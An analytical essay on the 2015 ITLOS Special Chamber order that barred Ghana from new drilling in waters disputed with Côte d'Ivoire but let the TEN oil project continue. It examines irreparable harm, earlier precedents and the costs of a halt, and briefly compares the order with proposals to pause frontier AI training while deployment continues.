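# Freezing New Drilling but Not Ongoing Operations: The 2015 Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire Order and the Parallel with AI Training Runs

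## The dispute, the oil fields and the 2015 order

The 2015 Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire order is a ruling on oil drilling in a part of the Gulf of Guinea that both countries claimed. Five judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), a court in Hamburg, issued it on 25 April 2015, more than two years before they decided where the boundary ran. They barred Ghana from any new drilling in the contested waters but declined to stop work on wells that Ghana's licensees had already drilled, so a large, half-built oil project went ahead while the case was pending. The ruling (from here on, the Order) is an example of provisional measures, which are binding instructions that a court issues to protect the parties' rights until it decides the case.

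Some people who worry about increasingly capable artificial intelligence propose a similar division, in which developers would stop frontier training runs but could keep existing systems in use. A frontier training run is the computation that produces a new AI model at or beyond the most capable level so far. Deployment means making a trained model available for use, inside or outside the company that built it. Post-training falls between the two. It is further training that changes the behaviour or abilities of an existing model, and it is unclear whether it counts as new activity or a continuation of the old. Anyone who wants to halt training but not deployment faces the same questions that the judges in Hamburg had to decide, namely what kind of harm justifies a freeze and how much of a burden it can fairly place on the party it binds. They also face the question that the two states later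 argued over, which is what counts as "new".

### The law and the court

Both states are parties to the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), the main treaty on what countries may do at sea. UNCLOS gives a coastal state exclusive rights to explore and exploit the resources of its continental shelf, meaning the seabed and subsoil off its coast, out to 200 nautical miles and in some places further. Côte d'Ivoire's *Request for the Prescription of Provisional Measures* (2015) relies heavily on the exclusivity of these sovereign rights. Article 77 bars anyone else from exploring or exploiting a state's shelf without its express consent, and Article 81 gives the coastal state the exclusive right to authorise and regulate drilling there "for all purposes". Article 246 also allows it to refuse scientific research that bears directly on the search for resources. Côte d'Ivoire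 drew on this to argue that information about the oil belonged to it, as well as the oil itself.

States with adjoining coasts have to settle the boundary between their continental shelves. Until they agree, Articles 74 and 83 oblige them not to jeopardise or hamper a final agreement. If talks fail, they can go to a court or an arbitral tribunal.

ITLOS is the standing court for such cases, but states can ask for a smaller panel instead of its full bench. Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire both did so, and their case went to a Special Chamber of five, with Judge Boualem Bouguetaia presiding. Article 290 allows the chamber to order provisional measures before judgment, either to preserve the parties' rights or to prevent serious harm to the marine environment.

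### From concessions to a lawsuit

Oil companies work at sea under concessions, licences that a state grants over marked blocks of seabed. In its written statement to the Special Chamber, Ghana (2015) traced its blocks to a 1968 map that divided its waters into 22 blocks. The westernmost block stopped at an equidistance line, a line on which every point is equally far from both coasts. In October 1970 Côte d'Ivoire granted a concession to a group led by Esso, and its eastern edge ran along the same line. President Félix Houphouët-Boigny's decree authorising the concession described that edge as "the border line separating the Ivory Coast from Ghana". Ivorian concessions of 2005 and 2006 also followed this line. When a survey ship working for one country needed room to turn round on the other side, that country asked its neighbour for permission. Ghana argued that both sides had therefore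 accepted the line as a boundary for more than forty years.

Côte d'Ivoire explained the same history as courtesy to a neighbour. As ITLOS recorded in its final decision of September 2017 (the Judgment), Côte d'Ivoire maintained that it had drawn its 1970 block so as not to overlap Ghana's, to avoid a conflict while the boundary was unsettled. Its concession contracts stated that the coordinates were "indicative" and did not mark the limits of national jurisdiction. It also pointed to objections it had raised in 1988 and 1992, though Ghana read the 1992 document as only an expression of hope.

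Tullow Oil, a British company licensed by Ghana, announced a major oil discovery in June 2007, and production from the resulting field, Jubilee, began in 2010. The discovery that matters most here came in March 2009, in what became the Tweneboa, Enyenra and Ntomme (TEN) fields. The two governments had set up a joint commission in 2008 to agree on a boundary. At its February 2009 meeting, Côte d'Ivoire told Ghana that it would not accept a line based on equidistance.

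By Ghana's count, Côte d'Ivoire then made three different claims in under three years. The first followed a meridian due south. The second, in May 2010, followed another meridian and took in roughly half as much sea. The third, in November 2011, followed an angle bisector, a line that halves the angle between the general directions of the two coasts. This left a triangle of contested water between the two countries' claims, narrow at the shore and wider out to sea. The disputed area covered about 30,000 square kilometres within 200 nautical miles.

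Ghana accused Côte d'Ivoire of changing its position once oil was found. Côte d'Ivoire accused Ghana of rushing to drill before anyone could stop it, citing four wells in the disputed area before 2009 and 34 between 2009 and 2014. The dates do not fully support either accusation. By Côte d'Ivoire's own chronology, its February 2009 statement came a month before the TEN discovery, so only Jubilee, which lies outside the disputed area, could have prompted it. And companies that have just found oil usually drill more wells, with or without a boundary dispute.

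Each side had also produced documents that fit poorly with its own case. In November 2009, nine months after Côte d'Ivoire had privately rejected the old line, its state oil company PETROCI was still showing that line to foreign investors as the border with Ghana. Ghana claimed that forty years of practice had settled the boundary, but in October 2011 its energy minister, answering a query from Tullow, wrote that the two countries "have not yet delimited their maritime boundary" and that this had always been public knowledge.

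On 26 September 2011 Côte d'Ivoire sent formal notices to oil companies working under Ghanaian licences, objecting to their activities in the waters it claimed. These notices very likely prompted Tullow's query. According to Ghana, nobody had told Tullow of the objection before then. The dispute became public the following month, when SweetCrudeReports' *Ghana, Ivory Coast in war of words over oil* (2011) reported an appeal from the Ivorian oil authorities for companies to stop drilling. The companies carried on, and Ghana approved the development plan for TEN in May 2013. Côte d'Ivoire sent a second round of notices in July 2014.

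The joint commission met ten times between 2008 and May 2014 without agreeing on a line. The two sides planned an eleventh meeting in Accra for the end of September 2014, and Ghana sent a draft agenda on 15 September. Four days later it cancelled the meeting, citing "unforeseen circumstances", and within hours gave notice that it was taking the dispute to arbitration. Ghana also withdrew a declaration, on file since 2009, that had exempted it from binding settlement of boundary disputes, so that the case could proceed. On 23 September its attorney general, Marietta Brew Appiah-Oppong, told a press conference that companies could keep working in the meantime, as Reuters' *Ghana says oil firms can keep working during border arbitration* (2014) reported. Côte d'Ivoire later quoted that remark to the judges as evidence that Ghana meant to present them with a fait accompli.

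In December the two governments agreed to move the case from arbitration to a special chamber of ITLOS, which the Tribunal formed on 12 January 2015. The timetable fixed in February meant the chamber could not decide the case before the second half of 2017. Ghana had three oil fields due to start producing in 2016. On 27 February Côte d'Ivoire asked the Special Chamber for provisional measures, and the judges heard both sides on 29 and 30 March.

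### How an offshore field comes into production

The activities the judges could sensibly freeze depended on how far the work had progressed, and an offshore field takes years to go from suspected oil to production.

The work begins with a seismic survey. A ship sends pulses of sound into the seabed and records the echoes, which geologists use to map the layers of rock without drilling. If the map looks promising, the company drills an exploration well to find out whether the rock holds oil or gas. If it does, the company drills appraisal wells at some distance from the first to learn how far the deposit extends and whether it is worth exploiting. The company waits for these results before drawing up a development plan, which the government must approve.

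Development requires more drilling, this time of wells meant to serve the field for years. Many of them never produce oil. A water-injection well pumps treated seawater into the reservoir to maintain the pressure that pushes oil towards the producing wells, and a gas-injection well sends gas back underground. IFC's *Tullow Oil*, a project description by the World Bank's private-sector lender, lists 17 wells for the first phase at Jubilee, eight of them injectors.

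A newly drilled well is not yet usable. It needs completion, which Côte d'Ivoire defined as all the operations inside a well after drilling that prepare it for the safe extraction of oil or gas. Crews may fracture the surrounding rock to improve the flow, and they install screens to hold back debris. Completion can come long after drilling. In July 2022, for example, S&P Global (2022) quoted Tullow on a "previously drilled" water-injection well at Enyenra that the company had just completed. If a court bans new drilling, it therefore matters whether the ban also covers completing wells that were drilled earlier.

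In deep water the wellheads sit on the seabed, and pipes and control cables link them to a floating production, storage and offloading vessel (FPSO). The FPSO is a ship, often a converted tanker, moored over the field. It separates the oil from gas and water, stores the oil and transfers it to other tankers. "First oil" is the industry's term for the day the first well delivers to the vessel.

### Where TEN stood in April 2015

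The TEN fields lie entirely inside the disputed area, about 60 kilometres off Ghana's coast in water one to two kilometres deep. According to Côte d'Ivoire, companies drilled 12 exploration wells there between 2006 and May 2013, when Ghana approved the development plan. The plan provided for up to 24 development wells, ten of which had to be ready by the start of production.

In a statement issued after the Order, Tullow Oil said the project was over 55 percent complete and all ten of those wells had been drilled. Tullow Oil's *TEN Project* (2016), a brochure marking the start of production, individually lists the five producers, four water injectors and one gas injector. Its timeline shows 11 wells drilled by January 2015, so the operator already had one more than it needed.

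The 55 percent figure covers the whole project, though, and much of the work was being done far from Ghana. The production vessel was in a Singapore shipyard, where contractors had been converting it from a tanker since October 2013. It left in January 2016 and reached the field in March. Côte d'Ivoire told the judges in February 2015 that companies were already installing equipment on the seabed, and produced satellite images of ships and drilling platforms in the area. The images are consistent with drilling alone. Tullow's timeline puts the arrival of the first installation vessels in July 2015, the same month Ghana gave the judges when it described the schedule in March 2015. If Tullow's dates are right, TEN had only drilled wells and a rig in the disputed area on the day of the Order. The pipes, control cables and production vessel came later, and oil first flowed in August 2016.

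| Stage | TEN |
|---|---|
| Exploration and appraisal | 2006 to May 2013 |
| Approval of the development plan | May 2013 |
| Ten wells for first oil drilled | by April 2015 |
| **The Order** | **25 April 2015** |
| Installation of seabed equipment | July 2015 to mid-2016 |
| Arrival of the production vessel | March 2016 |
| First oil | August 2016 |

The rest of the disputed area was further behind. Ghana had licensed nine blocks wholly or partly inside it, and the other eight were still in the exploration phase, with 12 wells between them. No field in the disputed area was producing oil, so the "existing operations" that the Special Chamber allowed to continue were mostly an unfinished project with years of work and billions of dollars behind it. In the comparison with AI, the closest parallel to a deployed system that earns money and has people depending on it is Jubilee, which was never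 at stake.

### What Côte d'Ivoire asked for and what the judges ordered

Côte d'Ivoire made five requests, listed in paragraph 25 of the Order, and Ghana asked the Special Chamber to refuse them all. In paragraph 108, the Chamber prescribed five measures. The Tribunal's rules allowed it to depart from what either side had proposed. ITLOS's *Special Chamber Prescribes Provisional Measures* (2015), the Tribunal's press release, lists both. The match between requests and measures below is approximate.

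| Côte d'Ivoire wanted Ghana to | The Special Chamber ordered |
|---|---|
| suspend all ongoing oil exploration and exploitation in the disputed area | (a) Ghana to ensure that no new drilling takes place there, whether by Ghana or under its control |
| grant no new permits for exploration or exploitation there | no measure on permits |
| prevent any use of information from past, ongoing or future exploration to Côte d'Ivoire's detriment | (b) the same, except for information already in the public domain |
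| take all steps needed to preserve the continental shelf, its subsoil and the waters above | (c) Ghana to monitor all activities there strictly and continuously, so as to prevent serious harm to the marine environment; (d) both states to prevent such harm and to cooperate in doing so |
| refrain from unilateral action that might prejudice Côte d'Ivoire's rights or aggravate the dispute | (e) both states to go on cooperating and to refrain from unilateral action that might aggravate the dispute |

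The request and the order differ most in the first row. Nigel Bankes (2015), in *ITLOS Special Chamber Prescribes Provisional Measures*, a commentary on a University of Calgary law blog, called the request for full suspension very far-reaching, given how much development had already taken place. The judges replaced "all ongoing" operations with "new drilling", which they did not define. None of the five measures expressly allows older work to continue. That permission has to be inferred from the reasons given a few paragraphs earlier, where the Special Chamber declined to suspend ongoing activities "in respect of which drilling has already taken place" because doing so would put an undue burden on Ghana. Measure (c), which requires monitoring, also suggests that older work could continue, since there would be little to monitor if everything had stopped.

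Côte d'Ivoire got nearly what it had asked for on information. But as Bankes observed, measure (b) restricts the use of exploration data, not its collection, so Ghana could continue seismic surveys as long as nobody drilled a new well. Côte d'Ivoire had also alleged pollution from drilling mud and spills. The judges found its evidence too weak to show an imminent risk of serious harm, but ordered monitoring anyway, reasoning that the parties should act with "prudence and caution". Measures (d) and (e) bind both countries equally, although Côte d'Ivoire had asked only for limits on Ghana.

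The 2015 order did not decide who owned the oil. At this stage Côte d'Ivoire had to show only that the rights it claimed were plausible, which is a low threshold, and that they faced a real and imminent risk of irreparable prejudice, meaning damage that money or other reparation could not later repair. The Special Chamber found both. When it decided the boundary in 2017, it concluded that Ghana had not violated Côte d'Ivoire's sovereign rights.

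The panel approved the measures unanimously. Its members included Thomas Mensah, a judge whom Ghana had appointed, as a party to such a case may do. In a separate opinion, published by ITLOS (2015), Mensah agreed that the rights Côte d'Ivoire claimed deserved some provisional protection but thought an order to suspend all ongoing operations would be inappropriate.

Tullow and Energy Voice both reported the outcome accurately but emphasized different parts of it. Tullow announced that the Special Chamber had rejected Côte d'Ivoire's request for a full suspension and that development work on TEN was continuing. Energy Voice ran the headline *Ghana blocked from drilling new oil wells in disputed area*. Tullow added that it would wait for the Ghanaian government to decide how to carry out the Order. The Chamber gave the two states until 25 May to report what they had done to comply.

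## Why drilling counted as harm that money could not repair

The Special Chamber stopped new drilling because it regarded a hole in the seabed as damage that no later payment could undo. In its view, Ghana could hand over the proceeds from any oil that turned out to belong to Côte d'Ivoire, but it could not restore the rock to its original state or take back what oil companies had learned by drilling.

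### The four steps of the test

Under Article 290(1) of UNCLOS, a court that appears to have jurisdiction may order whatever measures it "considers appropriate under the circumstances" to preserve the parties' rights. In ITLOS's *Verbatim Record* (2015) of the hearing on 29 March, Michel Pitron, a Paris lawyer acting for Côte d'Ivoire, pointed out that the provision neither specifies a type of damage nor requires urgency. Judges had added both conditions in earlier cases. In 2010, in a dispute over a detained ship called the *Louisa*, ITLOS required "a real and imminent risk" of irreparable prejudice to the rights at stake.

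By 2015, a state asking for provisional measures had to show that the court appeared at first look (prima facie) to have jurisdiction, that the right it claimed was plausible, and that the measure it wanted was linked to that right. It also had to show a real and imminent risk that the right would suffer irreparable prejudice before the judgment.

Jurisdiction was not in dispute, since both states had agreed to bring the case to the Special Chamber. Ghana accepted jurisdiction in its written statement but disputed everything else.

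According to a scholarly *Introductory Note* on the Tribunal's work in 2015, this was the first ITLOS order to make plausibility a condition. Côte d'Ivoire claimed exclusive rights in the disputed area to explore and exploit the seabed, to control confidential information about its resources, and to choose the oil companies and their terms. Ghana replied that the two countries had agreed on a boundary long ago and that the shape of the coast strongly favoured equidistance anyway. Alain Pellet, a French professor of international law on the Ivorian team, complained that Ghana had devoted two thirds of its observations to arguing about who would win. He said that courts start with an equidistance line, adjust it for the circumstances, and check that the result is not disproportionate, so the final boundary could well be different.

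Côte d'Ivoire also argued more narrowly that Ghana's line was not true equidistance. By its own calculation, part of the Enyenra field lay on the Ivorian side of a strict equidistance line, which would give it some oil to protect even under Ghana's preferred method. Ghana accused it of manipulating the calculation. The Special Chamber did not need to settle any of this, and it did not compare the strength of the two claims. In paragraph 62 of the Order, it found that Côte d'Ivoire had produced enough material to make its rights plausible, a test that Ghana's claim to the same water would also have passed.

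The Special Chamber also found the required link without difficulty, since Côte d'Ivoire claimed rights over the seabed and wanted Ghana to stop drilling into it. A request can fail at this point, as one did in the *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf Case (Greece v. Turkey)* (1976). Greece asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, to halt oil exploration and to order both countries to refrain from further military measures. The Court rejected the military request because Greece's lawsuit contained no claim about the use of force.

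On the risk of harm, the two sides first disagreed about timing. Ghana argued that a state which had watched the drilling for years could hardly call it urgent. Pitron answered that Côte d'Ivoire had no court to go to until Ghana withdrew its 2009 declaration. He added that companies planned 19 more wells in the disputed area by 2018, and that TEN would start producing about a year before the judgment. To count as imminent, the harm only had to be likely to happen before the judgment, and the companies' own published drilling plans were good evidence that it was.

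### The argument about the seabed

The harder question was whether the harm was irreparable. The Special Chamber dealt with this in a few paragraphs, beginning at paragraph 88. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Ghana could compensate Côte d'Ivoire later for lost oil revenue, so the loss of revenue is not irreparable.
2. The exploration and exploitation under way would physically alter the continental shelf.
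3. No compensation could restore the seabed and subsoil to their earlier state.
4. The judges might eventually find that some or all of the area belongs to Côte d'Ivoire.
5. The work could therefore damage Côte d'Ivoire's rights in a way that a judgment in its favour would not repair.

The Special Chamber conceded to Ghana that money could compensate for lost revenue. Pitron had argued that provisional measures should be available even where money could cover the damage, but the Chamber did not rely on that argument. It looked instead for a kind of loss that money could not repair.

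To show the physical damage, Pitron had presented the judges with slides on how a crew drills a well. A rotating bit crushes the rock while the crew pumps in drilling mud, which cools the bit, supports the walls of the hole and carries the fragments to the surface. The crew then lowers metal tubing into the hole, forces liquid cement behind it to fix it to the rock, and continues drilling. At TEN a well goes three to four kilometres into the rock. When the well reaches the oil, the crew uses explosives to fracture the surrounding rock so the oil can flow. Drilling takes 30 to 40 days on average. A company can later plug the well with cement, but the metal tubing stays in place and nobody can restore the crushed rock.

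This is hard to dispute, but why it matters is less obvious. A well is usually less than about a metre wide, a tiny part of the disputed area, and rock at that depth has few uses apart from the oil in it. If harm had to be large to count as irreparable, a borehole would probably not qualify.

The argument must therefore explain how a hole in the seabed harms a state's legal right. The most natural explanation is that changing a state's territory without its consent injures the state, however small the change. This has some support in UNCLOS, because Article 81 gives the coastal state the exclusive right to authorise drilling and makes no exception for drilling that does little damage. On this view, Côte d'Ivoire is harmed because someone else made an irreversible decision that belonged to it.

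### Ghana's objection that only money was at stake

Ghana thought this greatly overstated the importance of the rock. It told the judges that neither country wanted to keep the area pristine, because both wanted to produce oil there. If Côte d'Ivoire won, its complaint would be that Ghana had already taken some of the oil, and Ghana called that "a paradigm case where damages would provide a complete remedy". One could add that Côte d'Ivoire might inherit useful wells it would otherwise have had to pay for.

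Evidence for this includes a footnote to Pellet's speech, where he acknowledges that Côte d'Ivoire had itself awarded seismic exploration rights in two blocks partly inside the disputed area, in January 2012 and September 2013. Côte d'Ivoire's complaint that it had lost the choice of oil company was also awkward, because Tullow, which Ghana had chosen to run TEN, held Ivorian licences as well.

Pitron called Ghana's reasoning specious. He said Côte d'Ivoire stood to lose the right "to decide if, when and how" to work the area. A government might reasonably want to leave the oil in the ground, either for good or until prices rise, or to choose companies differently. Pitron complained that Ghana had no published criteria for choosing companies and had licensed one block to CAMAC Energy, which by its own account had no operating experience in Africa before 2010.

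The way a company drills can also affect how much oil a field yields. The development plan sets where the wells go and estimates how much oil the operator can recover. At Jubilee, according to Pitron, Tullow began development drilling in March 2008, 16 months before Ghana approved the plan. Pitron feared that TEN, which shared some infrastructure with Jubilee, would suffer from the same haste. If so, Côte d'Ivoire could win the field in 2017 but no longer be able to develop it as it wanted.

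Pitron's reply seems right as a matter of law, because UNCLOS gives a coastal state control over its shelf, not just a claim to the proceeds. It is less convincing as an account of what Côte d'Ivoire would have lost. An expert can estimate how much oil a badly placed well leaves behind, and a court can estimate the difference in price if Ghana sells the oil too early. These estimates would be rough, but courts routinely make rough estimates of damages. The one thing money clearly cannot restore is the option of never drilling, but Côte d'Ivoire showed little sign of wanting that option, since it was awarding exploration rights in the same waters.

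The reply may also be too broad. If losing control over a decision is always irreparable harm, then every unauthorised act on a contested shelf causes irreparable harm, including a survey by a ship that never touches the seabed. Any state could then freeze all activity in an area by making a plausible claim to it.

### What two earlier cases had decided

The International Court of Justice had already refused a similar request in the Aegean case. In 1973 Turkey had licensed its state oil company to explore parts of the seabed that Greece claimed. In August 1976 a Turkish research ship, the *MTA Sismik I*, began a seismic survey there, and within days Greece asked the Court to stop all exploration in the contested areas. Greece argued, much as Côte d'Ivoire later did, that if it chose not to explore its shelf, nobody else could do so without its express consent. The Court rejected the request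 by 12 votes to 1, with only the judge appointed by Greece dissenting.

The Court accepted that an unauthorised survey might infringe Greece's exclusive right. But Greece also had to show a risk of irreparable prejudice, and the Court did not find one. The ship set off small explosions underwater, recorded the results and moved on. Greece had not alleged a risk of physical damage to the seabed. Turkey had not built anything there or taken any oil, and the survey could not give Turkey new legal rights.

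Pitron turned this passage into a list of four criteria, any one of which would justify stopping work: a risk of physical damage, permanence, installations on the seabed, and the taking of resources. This goes further than the Court did. The Court mentioned these features to explain why one survey, which involved none of them, did not justify stopping work. It had no reason to decide whether a single well would have.

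In its written request, Côte d'Ivoire told the Special Chamber that, according to the Court, activities like Ghana's were likely "to justify recourse to its exceptional power" to order interim measures. But the Court used those words to make nearly the opposite point, that a possible infringement "does not, by itself, suffice" to justify such a step.

The second case, Guyana v. Suriname, did involve drilling. In 2007 an arbitral tribunal considered whether Guyana had acted unlawfully by allowing exploratory drilling in waters that Suriname also claimed. In reasoning that Bankes quotes, the tribunal distinguished activities that cause permanent physical change from those that do not. A state could generally carry out a seismic survey on its own, but it needed the other side's agreement to exploit oil. The tribunal was trying to protect each state's rights without blocking economic development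 during a boundary dispute, which can last many years.

This case was closer to Côte d'Ivoire's situation, but it did not settle the matter either. The tribunal wrote that some exploratory wells "might cause permanent damage", which suggests that others might not. It was also applying a different rule, the duty under Articles 74 and 83 not to jeopardise or hamper a final agreement, to which the Special Chamber returned in the Judgment. Less serious conduct can breach that duty. The tribunal explained that anything serious enough to justify provisional measures would easily count as hampering an agreement. Côte d'Ivoire needed the reverse to be true, but a well might damage negotiations without doing irreparable harm. The award still helped Côte d'Ivoire to some extent, because the tribunal had taken its physical test from the Aegean decision, which was about provisional measures.

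Ghana argued that neither case applied because Greece and Suriname had wanted to keep the seabed untouched. Pitron replied that both had oil plans of their own, and the record supports him at least on Greece. Greece had complained, among other things, that Turkey's survey would weaken Greece's bargaining position when selling exploitation licences.

Pellet said he knew of no other state that had carried out oil operations on this scale in an area it recognised as disputed, and he mentioned that the Philippines had suspended gas exploration while its case against China was pending. This is some evidence that states normally show restraint, though they can have many reasons for it besides a belief that drilling does irreparable harm.

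The Special Chamber cited neither case, though both parties had relied on them. Bankes thought the Order looked consistent with both, and on drilling he is probably right. The emphasis on lasting physical change also addresses the worry that a right to decide would make every intrusion irreparable, because a survey leaves the rock unchanged. The Special Chamber's treatment of information is harder to reconcile with the Aegean decision.

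### Information as a second irreversible loss

When a government sells the right to explore a block, the price depends partly on what the buyers know. If companies have already learned from somebody else's wells whether and where the block holds oil, the government may have to bargain from a weaker position, and it cannot undo the disclosure. Greece made this argument to the International Court of Justice in 1976 and lost. The Court thought that such a breach "might be capable of reparation by appropriate means", but did not explain what those means were.

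Ghana responded that no provision of UNCLOS supported the right Côte d'Ivoire was claiming. It also assured the judges that it would properly record the information gathered in the disputed area and would be able to give it to Côte d'Ivoire if they ordered this at the end of the case. The Special Chamber noted this undertaking in paragraphs 92 and 93 and accepted it, but still ordered measure (b).

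Handing over the data would give Côte d'Ivoire access to it, but not exclusive access, because Ghana, Tullow and anyone they had told would still have it. The Special Chamber reasoned that a coastal state has all the rights it needs to explore and exploit its shelf, and that exclusive access to information about the resources was plausibly one of them. Losing that exclusivity created a risk of irreversible prejudice. Measure (b) addressed that risk by limiting the use of unpublished data.

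It is not clear why the Special Chamber thought this loss irreversible when the Court in The Hague had thought it reparable. The judges cannot have relied only on the fact that a well reveals more than a survey, because measure (b) covers information from all exploration, including surveys. Perhaps it mattered more that they were asked for a milder measure, a restriction on the use of data, whereas Greece had wanted the survey ship stopped. Such a restriction is much less burdensome than stopping a ship or a drilling rig, and judges may be more willing to recognise a risk when guarding against it imposes little burden.

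The measure extended to information that companies had gathered before the Order, but Bankes could see no reason why it covered only information from exploration and not from production. He was also surprised that the judges did not make the measure broader, since they had accepted that new data in the hands of oil companies could harm the eventual owner. The measure must also have been difficult to police, because Tullow dealt with both governments and Ghana was supposed to ensure that Tullow did not use what it had learned under one set of licences when it negotiated for another.

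### A survey, a first well and a year of production

The physical test and the compensation test rank activities differently. Suppose a company does a seismic survey of a contested block, then drills a first well, and some years later produces oil for a year.

| | Seismic survey | First well | Year of production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting physical change | none to speak of | a lined hole, kilometres deep | oil removed, equipment on the seabed |
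| What the company learns | where oil might be | whether oil is there | how the reservoir behaves |
| What a court would have to price | the lost secrecy of the data | the lost secrecy of the data | mainly the oil sold |
| Under the Order | allowed, with limits on using the data | banned | allowed from wells already drilled |

Production causes the most physical change, but it is also the easiest to compensate for. A field that yields 50,000 barrels a day produces about 18 million barrels a year, and the operator measures them. Ghana told the judges that detailed records of the petroleum recovered were standard practice in the industry. A court could multiply the recorded volume by the market price and subtract the costs.

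The first well produces no oil for sale, but the harm it does may be harder to price than the loss of oil. If the well is dry, Côte d'Ivoire would lose no oil revenue from that block, but it could no longer sell exploration rights to companies hoping to find oil there. No one knows what those companies would have paid. A survey can do similar but smaller harm by making a block look less promising than companies had assumed.

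The Special Chamber's premises support conflicting conclusions about production. Pitron had argued that extraction is inherently irreversible because nobody pumps the oil back. The judges agreed that exploitation would alter the shelf, but they also held that Ghana could repay lost revenue, and they let TEN go ahead largely because stopping it would burden Ghana. Irreparable harm alone does not explain why Ghana could begin to empty a reservoir it had already drilled into but could not drill a new well that might find nothing.

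### The second well

Bankes thought the ban was also hard to justify for some of the new wells. Suppose a company had drilled one well in the disputed area and found oil. Any prudent operator would want to drill a second to appraise the find. As Bankes read the Order, Ghana had to prevent this unless work on the second well had already begun. But the first well had already damaged the seabed, and he found it hard to see how another into the same geological structure would do irreparable harm. Any money Ghana owed could be calculated afterwards.

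The problem was practical because companies had announced plans to drill at least five more wells in the disputed area, outside TEN, over the next two years.

The objection is a good one if the harm is damage to the rock, and it gets stronger with each well. It is weaker if the harm is loss of control, because each well involves a separate decision and drilling the first does not authorize the second. A follow-up well also lets the company learn how big the field is, which greatly affects the field's value, and brings production closer. The reasons to stop second wells therefore have more to do with control and information than with the state of the seabed.

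Bankes also doubted that the freeze merely preserved the existing position. A company that has spent heavily on a discovery and cannot follow it up will press Ghana for a solution, and with the judgment at least two years away, the only one was Côte d'Ivoire's agreement. The freeze therefore weakened the bargaining position of Ghana, which could otherwise have kept drilling without that agreement. It gave Côte d'Ivoire something close to a veto over new wells in the whole disputed area, although Côte d'Ivoire had so far shown only that its claim was plausible.

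## Why existing work was allowed to continue, and what the freeze cost

To spare Ghana heavy financial losses, the Special Chamber let work on existing wells continue, which allowed more of the damage it had called irreparable. It recognised in paragraph 88 of the Order that this work would also alter the shelf, and gave its reasons for allowing it in paragraphs 99 to 101. Putting financial losses ahead of irreparable damage seems backwards.

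### How the judges weighed the two claims

Existing work was allowed to continue partly because irreparable prejudice is necessary but not sufficient for provisional measures. Article 290(1) refers to "the respective rights of the parties", and Ghana based much of its defence on those words. In its written statement, Ghana argued that the judges had to balance the two countries' rights and that no measure should create "an undue burden" for either. The Special Chamber adopted that phrase a month later.

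Mensah (2015), in *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Mensah*, explained this by starting from a 1996 order in a boundary dispute between Cameroon and Nigeria. In that order, the International Court of Justice held that interim measures should protect whatever rights might turn out to belong to either side. Until the case is decided, each country has only a claim, and the claims usually conflict. Every month of Ghanaian work would be an intrusion if the seabed belonged to Côte d'Ivoire, but a halt would keep Ghana from using its own seabed for more than two years if it belonged to Ghana. Mensah concluded that a court has to weigh one claim against the other.

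Ghana had also quoted a 2006 opinion by Ronny Abraham, a French judge, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills. Abraham wrote that a court faced with conflicting rights "cannot avoid weighing those rights against each other". The quotation was well chosen because Abraham now sat on the Special Chamber as Côte d'Ivoire's appointee. He had also written that a court must give some thought to who is right before it tells a state what to do. Ghana wanted the Chamber to do this too, since it considered the Ivorian case weak.

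The Special Chamber weighed the burdens without openly comparing the strength of the claims. Mensah found it harder to set that strength aside. In his first paragraph he doubted that Côte d'Ivoire's claim had "serious prospects of success", before accepting that plausibility was the only test at that stage. Later in the opinion he praised the Order for recognising that Ghana's activities were reasonable, and for taking account of Ghana's contention that Côte d'Ivoire had long known of them and acquiesced. Whether Côte d'Ivoire had acquiesced was one of the main questions still to be decided, and Mensah was probably reading some of his own view into the Order. Such views are difficult to exclude altogether, because the more likely Ghana was to win, the more likely a halt would turn out to have been a mistake.

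Weighing the burdens explains why the order treated old and new wells differently. Both altered the seabed, and both took a decision away from Côte d'Ivoire. But for Ghana, not starting a well mostly meant waiting, while stopping TEN meant halting a large project midway. The word "undue" also implies that Ghana could fairly be asked to bear some burden, and the judges evidently thought the drilling ban acceptable. They did not say how large a burden had to be to count as undue.

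### What Ghana said a halt would cost

Ghana's evidence came mostly from Tullow, which had an obvious interest in the result. Paul McDade, Tullow's chief operating officer, supplied a witness statement, and an official from Ghana's finance ministry supplied another. These are the main figures in Ghana's written statement:

| Amount | What it covered | Source |
|---|---|---|
| over $4.5 billion | investment made in reliance on the old boundary line | Ghana, with no source given |
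| over $3 billion | Tullow's investment in the disputed area to date | Tullow |
| about $1 billion | exploration and appraisal at TEN, 2006 to November 2012 | Tullow |
| about $4 billion | further development of TEN before first oil, about half of it already spent | Tullow |
| over $1.25 million a day | a drilling rig and related services | Tullow |
| $1 billion to $2 billion | extra cost of a suspension, before any effect on financing | Tullow |
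| $2.2 billion | TEN's expected contribution to Ghana in 2017 | finance ministry |

The $4.5 billion figure is the least reliable of these. Exploration and development spending at TEN adds up to about $3 billion, which matches Tullow's own total. Drilling by other companies in the disputed area may account for some of the difference, or Ghana may have included money that its licensees had promised but not yet spent.

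Most of this money should not count as a cost of stopping, because the companies had already spent the $3 billion and letting TEN continue would not undo that. Economists call such spending a sunk cost and advise investors to ignore it. The relevant cost is how much worse off Ghana and its licensees would have been if work had halted than if it had continued. Judges have some reason to consider past spending, because it may show that a party relied in good faith on its neighbour's behaviour. But that is an argument about fairness, and it depends on what the neighbour did and when.

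Past spending can also make a halt more expensive, because a half-built project ties up crews, contractors and specialised equipment. Ghana warned that partners might leave and that unfinished infrastructure "would be seriously degraded, if not rendered unusable". Ghana might then need several years and large sums to get back to where it was in 2015. Tullow added that people who knew the project would move to other jobs and might not return. If a halt ruins equipment, the lost value is a real cost of the halt. A halt would also have saved only some of the $2 billion of development money not yet spent. Much of that money was committed under fixed-price contracts, so the rest would have been wasted on cancellation charges and idle time.

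The best single measure of the burden is therefore Tullow's estimate of $1 billion to $2 billion in added costs. Ghana's written statement does not break this down, but the cost of the rig allows a partial check. At $1.25 million a day, a rig and its services would cost about $1.1 billion over the 29 months between the Order and the Judgment. But no sensible company would keep paying full price for an idle rig. The rig was almost certainly the *West Leo*, whose hire was later disputed in a London lawsuit. In the High Court ruling, *Seadrill Ghana v Tullow Ghana*, Teare (2018) recorded a hire of about $600,000 a day, and Tullow could suspend work at any time by paying 70 percent of that. A suspension for the whole 29 months would have cost around $370 million. With the production vessel and the seabed contractors added, the lower end of Tullow's range seems believable. The upper end may also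 be right, but it is harder to check.

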